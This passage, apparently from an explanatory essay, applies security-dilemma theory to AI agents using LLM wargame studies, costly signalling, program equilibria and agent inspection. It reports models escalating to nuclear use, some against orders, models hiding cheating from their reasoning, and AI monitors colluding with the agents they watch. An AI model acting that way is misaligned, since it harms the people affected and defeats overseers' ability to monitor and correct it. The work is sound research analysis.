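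All eight models in *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulates a dispute over Greenland, escalated more when the scenario emphasised coercion. In one game Mistral Large 3, playing the United States, reached the highest level of escalation while telling few lies. It justified its moves in legal language, so a monitor that looked only for deception could have missed the escalation.

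The language a model reasons in can affect its advice. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a non-nuclear rival. The prompt said that the leadership expected to win. When the nuclear power was already winning easily, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a nuclear launch in 40% of runs in English and in none in Japanese. In a separate test with an English prompt, it recommended a launch 93% of the time when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese.

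GPT-5.2 launched in at least 93% of Touchent's runs in every language, yet it never deliberately chose all-out nuclear war in Payne's tournament. The rival in Touchent's scenario could not retaliate, so fear can't explain the launches. They suggest that a model may show little restraint when a prompt asks it to win, which is a different problem from misreading a rival. Touchent's models include Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are among the newest in these simulations but older than the Claude models in Wu and Shi's whistleblower study.

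### Agents that believe they are under threat

Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, varied only what agents believed about each other. They placed 25 agents with different personalities in a virtual town for three simulated days and divided them into two arbitrary groups. Throughout, they inserted statements into the agents' perceptions and memories so that some "felt" that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither.

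Agents that believed in a physical threat committed more hostile acts, such as interrupting a meeting to denounce the other group. Believing in a threat to traditions had about half the effect, and added almost nothing when the agents also believed in a physical threat. The researchers found patterns in the model's activations that corresponded to each kind of threat and to hostility. Strengthening the threat patterns made the model's responses modestly more hostile, so the statements about threats seem to have affected more than the agents' choice of words.

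This is good evidence for one half of the spiral model, that an actor that feels threatened becomes hostile. It doesn't test the other half, that the actor comes to feel threatened by misreading an innocent act. The agents also couldn't discover that the other group was harmless, because the statements continued whatever the other group did.

The hostility was only weakly self-reinforcing. It peaked early and then declined, and a more hostile hour was followed by only slightly more hostility in the next. Fewer hostile acts followed when agents from the two groups had more peaceful contact. However, this contact arose on its own, so something else about the situation may have caused both the friendly conversations and the drop in hostility.

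Abdurahman and colleagues used Mistral models because widely used ones such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility, so their results may overstate how readily a commercial model would turn hostile in a similar town. Payne's games suggest that this suppression is a weak safeguard when the task is to win a war.

### Attempts to make models escalate less

In the best-known early simulation, from 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models run eight nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the models chose among 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear strikes. Elbaum and Panter (2025) report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that all the models escalated at first, tended towards arms races and never de-escalated over a whole simulation. GPT-4-Base, the only model not trained on human feedback, escalated most. The others were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude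 2.0 and Llama 2, all now very old. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) add in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and that violent and nuclear actions were rare. They also report that Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 12 later models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders, and found that better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

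Elbaum and Panter repeated the part of Rivera's simulation that begins without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. They tried several simple changes. Lowering the model's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. They also had the model write down its private thoughts before acting. The score fell by 57% when they told it to think about de-escalation, and by 28% when they told it to balance the nation's objectives against the risk of provoking others.

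A short reminder of the spiral model's central lesson, that rivals may find offensive weapons threatening and may misinterpret one's actions, cut the score by only 8%. This result comes from ten runs of one small model, and a stronger model might make better use of the advice.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, but their results only weakly support this. As they acknowledge, their score measures escalation, not whether a nation achieved its aims or stayed safe. Every nation in a simulation also received the same instructions, so the calmer nations never faced a rival that was still escalating. GPT-5.2's record in Payne's open-ended games suggests what could happen to a calmer nation facing such a rival.

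### Forgiving a single hostile move

Whether two security seekers fall into a lasting conflict depends on how they respond to one bad move. In *Playing Repeated Games with Large Language Models*, first released in 2023, Elif Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against an opponent that defected once and cooperated from then on. GPT-4 never cooperated again after that defection. It became more forgiving when the prompt mentioned that the other player sometimes made mistakes. Alder's agent has to keep the same possibility in mind when Birch's agent strikes.

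The agent in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) was easier to bring back to cooperation. It was competing with an opponent for profit, and both earned more if both kept their output low. In one round the researchers made the opponent raise its output sharply, and the agent raised its own in return. In the next round they cut the opponent's output to well below the agent's, and the agent immediately went back to cooperating. But the researchers made that cut, and two agents left to themselves might each have waited for the other to go first.

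*Be Careful Who You Trust* (Liu, Dalton and colleagues, 2026) appears to come closest to testing distorted moves in an assurance game. Copies of the same model took turns choosing between joining a group effort and playing safe. The payoff for joining was 4 if enough agents joined and 0 otherwise, while the payoff for playing safe was always 2. The researchers secretly reversed some agents' choices, and later agents saw only the reversed choices, each with an invented justification.

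In groups of five, where three agents had to join, the effort succeeded 97% of the time when the researchers reversed one agent's choices. When they reversed four agents' choices, it succeeded only 12% of the time, but the agents' original choices would have led to success 78% of the time. The models kept trying to cooperate even though the effort usually failed.

This apparent forgiveness was often a mistake, because the reversed choices were the ones that counted, and an agent that kept joining usually got nothing. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's games, by contrast, the other side really did act peacefully and only the log is wrong. The agents also had little time to become suspicious, because most of their games lasted four rounds or fewer.

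An agent can also say that it wants to repair a relationship, but its actions may not match its words. In *From Apology to Action* (2026), models could apologise and offer compensation after defecting in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, but they often defected again after promising to cooperate. Claude sometimes proposed that both players choose option A to reduce their penalties or restore cooperation, although option A was defection. The exchanges don't show whether a model that talked this way was trying to manipulate its opponent, had misunderstood the payoffs, or had written one thing and chosen another. Birch's agent would face the same uncertainty about a friendly message from Alder's.

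## What AI systems could learn about each other's intentions

Besides reading friendly messages from Alder's agent, Birch's agent can look at what Alder's agent has equipped itself to do, which sometimes reveals a good deal about its intentions. Jervis worked out in 1978 that how much it reveals depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and whether an observer can tell preparations for one from preparations for the other.

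### Four kinds of security dilemma

Attack can have the advantage because it is cheaper than defense or because it helps to strike first. Suppose that 50 defensive missiles can offset 100 attacking ones. A state that faces 100 new missiles builds 50, its rival needs only 25 more to restore its position, and the race dies out. If it takes 200 missiles to offset 100, each reply is larger than the move that provoked it. Timing matters most in a crisis. If whoever strikes first is likely to win, a frightened state can't wait for better evidence of its rival's intentions, and even a state that wants only security may attack.

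| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers can't tell attack from defence | The worst case. Security seekers buy the same arms as expansionists and have reason to strike first. | A dilemma remains, but both sides can be fairly safe. Most periods of history come closest to this. |
| Observers can tell them apart | No dilemma, but aggression may pay. Security seekers can show what they are by buying only defences, and an expansionist's purchases give warning. | The safest case. Defence is cheap and alarms nobody. |

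Before 1914, Europe's leaders behaved as if they were in the worst of these cases, because they remembered Bismarck's quick victories, expected the next war to be short, and saw little difference between offensive and defensive forces. They were actually in a different case, since trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks that, with a better understanding of the technology, even Germany could have made itself safe by fortifying its borders.

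Diplomats at the disarmament conferences between the wars spent much of their time trying to separate offensive weapons from defensive ones. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, because a weapon is one or the other "according to which end of it you are looking at". John Simon, the British foreign secretary, replied that people could recognise the clear cases even if nobody could draw an exact line between the two kinds. Jervis largely sides with Simon. Forts are the clearest defensive weapon, because they can't advance into a neighbour's territory. Weapons that depend on surprise are almost always for attack.

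A fort doesn't prove that its owner is peaceful, because an expansionist may want to secure one border before attacking across another. According to Churchill, the German foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of Central Europe would rethink their foreign policies once Germany had fortified its western border and France could no longer march in.

### Whether AI capabilities reveal their purpose

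Few features of an AI system are as clearly defensive as a fort. A data centre can run a program that repairs software or one that breaks into it, and an observer can't tell which by counting the chips. General skill is just as ambiguous, because it can serve either purpose.

Suppose an AI system finds a flaw in a digital signature scheme that banks use to check that payment orders are genuine. If the system tells the scheme's designers, they can repair or withdraw it, and everyone who relies on it is safer. The same work is preparation for forging payment orders if the system keeps the flaw secret.

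The two cases differ in whether the finder keeps the flaw secret. A flaw is useful for attack mainly while the other side doesn't know about it, so a hidden flaw is one of Jervis's weapons of surprise. Alder's agent could have told Birch about the old login it found. By keeping the login secret, it made its security check more like a concealed weapon, whatever its reasons. But Birch can't see the flaws that Alder's agent doesn't report.

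The size of a build-up can be evidence of intent even when the type of weapon is not. In January 1939 Mussolini told the British prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, that Hitler was arming for defence. Chamberlain replied that Germany was already too strong for any combination of powers to attack successfully, and asked why it wanted more weapons. Alder could ask the same about the twenty copies of itself that Birch's agent wants to run. However, Chamberlain had some idea of how many divisions it would take to invade Germany. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much computing power a warehouse company needs to be safe from AI intruders, and the amount changes whenever a better model comes out.

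It is also unclear whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks without improving defences to match, conflict could become cheaper, more widespread and harder to detect. The advantage depends largely on how quickly defenders can make repairs. Designers can withdraw an unused signature scheme at once, but replacing one that millions of devices rely on could take years, even though finding the flaw takes an attacker no more effort. Where repairs are slow, AI systems are probably in Jervis's worst case.

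### Restraint that an expansionist would not copy

An agent whose equipment reveals little can try to show its intentions by giving something up. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), Kydd showed that this can work if trustworthy actors will take bigger risks to cooperate than untrustworthy ones will. According to a footnote in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, a concession of no military value reveals nothing about intentions, because an aggressive state would make it too. If the concession gives up too much, even a peaceful state won't make it.

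Suppose Alder's and Birch's agents will deal with each other twice, first in a trial on a few minor servers and then over their whole networks. When the whole networks are at stake, peace is worth 1 to a security seeker, striking a peaceful neighbour 0.5, a fight 0, and being struck while peaceful −1. For an expansionist, peace is worth 0.5 and striking a peaceful neighbour 1, and the other values are the same. In the trial, every payoff scales with the stakes. Mistrust is 60% on both sides, and in a single meeting a security seeker would strike if its mistrust were above one third.

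Each agent expects security seekers to be peaceful in the trial and expansionists to strike, and treats the other's behavior as proof of its type. The table shows what each type can expect from the two meetings combined.

| Stakes of the trial | Security seeker is peaceful in the trial | Security seeker strikes | Expansionist is peaceful in the trial | Expansionist strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
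| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 1.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 | −0.10 | 0.50 |

At stakes of 0.75, a peaceful security seeker has a 40% chance of meeting another one. If it does, it gains 0.75 in the trial and 1 afterwards. Otherwise it loses 0.75 in the trial and then defends itself, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 1.75 − 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.25. Striking would bring only 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15 and ruin the second meeting, so the security seeker stays peaceful. The expansionist prefers to strike, because it gives up too much by waiting. A peaceful trial therefore proves good intentions, and mistrust falls from 60% to zero.

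When the stakes are only 0.25, the expansionist does better by behaving well and attacking later, so good behaviour is weak evidence of good intentions. When the stakes are 1.25, even a security seeker attacks. In this example, any trial with stakes between 0.5 and 1 will separate the two types.

Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, quote Kydd's conclusion that security seekers can always find such a signal, however little they trust each other at first. This holds in the example, but the range of stakes that works narrows as mistrust grows. At 90% mistrust, the stakes of the trial must be between about 10.5% and 11.8% of those of the main meeting, and agents who were slightly wrong about each other's payoffs would choose stakes outside that range. The result also depends on an expansionist's gain from attacking. If striking a peaceful neighbour were worth 1.5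 to it instead of 1, no trial would separate the types at 90% mistrust.

People do worse than the theory predicts. Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, mostly students, play a game like this one for money, with randomly assigned types and six levels of stakes in the trial. Medium stakes worked best, as Kydd expected. When the stakes were lowest, fewer than 60% of the players who cooperated in the trial were security seekers, compared with nearly 85% when the stakes were highest. But when each player had only a one-in-three chance of being a security seeker, pairs of security seekers ended up in conflict 60% to 80% of the time, even at medium stakes. Some of this conflict may come from human caution or miscalculation, which software might avoid. The same experiment would be easy to run with language models.

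### Restraint by a party that is growing stronger

Kydd found that weak states may be more willing to show restraint, because they gain little safety from an arms race with a rival that can always outbuild them. But their weakness can make that restraint hard to interpret. Yoder (2026) argues in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a weak state with hostile aims also has good reason to cooperate, particularly if it expects to become strong, because cooperation lets it grow without provoking others to stop it. His example is China in the early 2000s, which had done little to upset the international order. American observers could not tell whether China accepted that order or was waiting until it was strong enough to challenge it.

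Yoder writes about states, but his argument applies even more strongly to an AI system that gets more capable with every version. While its developers can switch it off, the system would behave well whether or not it had goals of its own. Its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence about what it would do once nobody could switch it off.

The same problem limits how much agents can learn about each other under strict rules. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* argues that when a state answers every act in kind, hostile states have a strong reason to cooperate, so their cooperation reveals less about their intentions. If Alder and Birch signed a contract with a ruinous fine for break-ins, their agents would probably leave each other alone, but neither company would find out what the other's agent would do without the fine. That may be a good tradeoff for companies that only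 want to ship freight.

Restraint also has drawbacks for honest parties. Yoder observes that a state which disarms to reassure one neighbour becomes weaker against all the others. Similarly, if Alder's agent deleted its scanning tools to calm Birch, it would be less able to catch real intruders. It would do better to send Birch a list of every weakness it had found in Birch's systems. A security seeker would want the list only so that the holes get closed, while an expansionist would be giving away its best means of attack. But an expansionist could report three minor flaws and keep the serious one, which is the kind of easy concession that Kydd's footnote warns about. To rule that out, Birch would have to look inside Alder's agent.

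### Programs that read each other's code

Someone who means to keep a promise loses nothing by attaching a penalty for breaking it, so such promises should be an ideal way to reassure a rival. Yoder thinks they are scarce between states because the public is less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to a rival than for backing down from a threat. Software might make them easier to make. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action, and each program reads the other's source code before acting. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one.

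In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each side gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In an ordinary single game, both sides defect. But if both submit the same program, which cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise, both get 3. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) points out that this solution is brittle because both players must submit exactly the same program. If Alder and Birch wrote programs that behaved identically but differed by a single space, both programs would defect.

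A better program, called FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. When two FairBots meet, this seems circular, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they still cooperate. According to the theorem, if a proof system can prove that a statement would be true if the system could prove it, then the system can prove the statement. Here, the system can show from the code that a proof of "the two FairBots cooperate" would make both programs cooperate. A proof of that statement must therefore exist, and both programs find it and cooperate. As long as the proof system never proves anything false, no program can defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates.

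Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a version that gives up if it finds no proof below a certain length. This version still cooperates with itself if the length limit is high enough. They also wrote the theory in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

Programs can also simulate each other instead of proving things about each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies its action. If the probability is 10%, two such programs simulate each other about ten levels deep on average before one simulated copy cooperates and the rest copy it. However, the program also cooperates 10% of the time with an opponent that always defects. With three players, each simulation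 starts nearly two more on average, so the simplest version may never finish.

An agent that used FairBot could get round the problem of mistrust. It would need to know only what its neighbour's program would do in this one encounter, not whether the neighbour was a security seeker or an expansionist. Even at 99% mistrust, it could keep the peace with the rare program it could prove peaceful and defend itself against the others. But it would learn almost nothing about its neighbour's intentions in general.

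*Math for AI safety* (2026) calls the FairBot result a proof of concept. Hammond and colleagues describe much of this work as theoretical and list practical ways for agents to make themselves transparent as an open problem. A language model is not a short program that anyone can reason about, but it can write one. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models submitted strategies as Python code that could read and respond to an opponent's code. On the paper's benchmark for reasoning about such programs, the best models scored above 85%. Alder's agent could therefore hand a single decision, such as whether to shut down Birch's servers, to a script short enough for Birch's agent to check.

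Birch would still have to be sure that the script it read was the one that ran, and that Alder's agent had no other way to attack. Alder could also replace the script the next day. If programs can make promises credible, they can also make threats credible. Hammond and colleagues note that agents could use commitments for coercion as well as for defence against it. Alder could write a script that attacks unless Birch hands over its customer list, and Birch could verify that script just as easily.

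### Inspecting a system that learned its behaviour

Inspecting the agent itself is harder. A language model's behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and its aims aren't written down anywhere in them. Probes like the ones Wu and Shi used on Gemma would help only with aims the inspectors had thought to look for. A rival with all of Alder's weights would still have trouble identifying the aims of Alder's agent.

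Duclaux and colleagues consider partial transparency, where a program gets only a rough idea of which program it faces. For example, an agent might be able to send its rival test questions, or might know only that both run on models from the same company. The researchers varied how much programs in a prisoner's dilemma could learn about each other. When programs could learn more, more cooperation was stable, and more of it emerged in a simulation where successful programs became more common. The programs were simple and came from a fixed set, so the result shows that partial knowledge can in principle be enough for cooperation, but not that language models would use it well.

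The researchers regard this cooperation as a danger. Developers often rely on one AI system to monitor another, and the monitoring fails if the two can recognise each other and collude. The transparency that would help Alder's and Birch's agents avoid conflict might also help a monitor and the agent it is watching hide each other's misconduct.

Even knowing that another agent runs on the same model could be useful. Hammond and colleagues describe an argument that an agent facing a near-copy of itself should expect the copy to choose as it does. For an agent that reasons this way and has the security seeker's payoffs above, peace is the better choice when both agents are at least 60% likely to make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since choosing peace doesn't cause the copy to choose it. The reasoning is also risky in practice, because two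 agents that run on the same model may have very different instructions.

Inspection is risky for the side being inspected. Someone with a copy of Alder's weights could search for inputs that trick its agent, or run the agent for their own purposes. *Conditional Recall* (2025) explains that this is a general problem, since people often need to share private information to cooperate, but the recipient can't credibly promise not to exploit it later. A neutral inspector could examine both agents and tell each side only the answers to agreed questions, but both companies would have to trust it with everything.

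Jervis thought inspection could help a good deal when each side would cooperate if it expected the other to. It would calm immediate fears and warn of later trouble, although even a perfect system couldn't guarantee that the other side would not turn aggressive. He also recommended splitting a large deal into many small ones, so that each side loses little if the other cheats. AI agents could take this further than states, with an inspection before every transaction. They may need to, because an agent can receive new instructions in seconds, while an army usually takes years to re-equip.

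### Reading an agent's written reasoning

If Birch could read the reasoning that Alder's agent wrote before it kept the login, it might find a note about intruders. Governments have seldom had such access to each other's reasoning, apart from the occasional intercepted telegram. A shared record of how each agent interpreted the other's moves would also let two security seekers correct a misreading.

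An agent's written reasoning is useful only if it reflects what drives the agent's behaviour, and training can weaken that connection. If developers penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating, the model can learn to keep cheating without mentioning it. Someone who read only the reasoning would then think the model's behaviour had improved.

A developer normally wants accurate reasoning from its own model because it helps the developer find faults. It has less incentive to want this when a rival also reads the reasoning. If an alarming sentence could lose Alder a contract or provoke an attack, its engineers would be tempted to train the agent not to write such sentences, perhaps without meaning to deceive anyone. Birch would then be reading the equivalent of telegrams that the tsar knew the British were opening. The reasoning would remain good evidence only if Birch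 could check how Alder had trained its agent, which would again require inspection.

### Whether reassurance invites exploitation

Someone who accepts the deterrence model would object to most of these measures, because an expansionist that sees its neighbour disarm, open its records or hand over a list of weaknesses will conclude that the neighbour is afraid and press harder. In the simulated crises, GPT-5.2's rivals took advantage of its restraint in much the same way.

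Jervis adds that reassurance can cause trouble even between parties that both want peace. A state that stresses how much it values cooperation suggests that it can't do without it, so the other side can threaten to walk away unless it gets better terms. Yoder describes the resulting conflict: a state has to show a rival that their goals are compatible to reassure it, but in a bargain the state gains by appearing to want more and care more than it does. If Alder and Birch are renegotiating their prices while their agents try to calm each other down, each company has a reason to sound both tough and friendly.

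The objection is strongest against unlimited restraint. In the trial described earlier, a security seeker risks only 0.75, and it abandons restraint after one betrayal. An agent that relies on FairBot risks nothing in that encounter, because it holds back only when it has proof that the other agent will too. Conditional measures like these meet many of the deterrence model's requirements, since an aggressor can expect resistance.

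Unconditional restraint is also safer if it gives up the ability to attack and keeps the ability to defend. The naval agreements that Japan and the United States reached in 1922 came close to doing this. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the Americans agreed not to fortify their islands in the Pacific. A Japanese diplomat later described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense". Alder and Birch could make a similar agreement, in which each deletes its logins and its notes on the other's weaknesses and scans only its own servers. Neither would become easier to break into. But their agreement would be easier to reverse than the naval one, because Alder's agent could draw up a new list of Birch's weaknesses overnight, while a navy needs years to replace its battleships.
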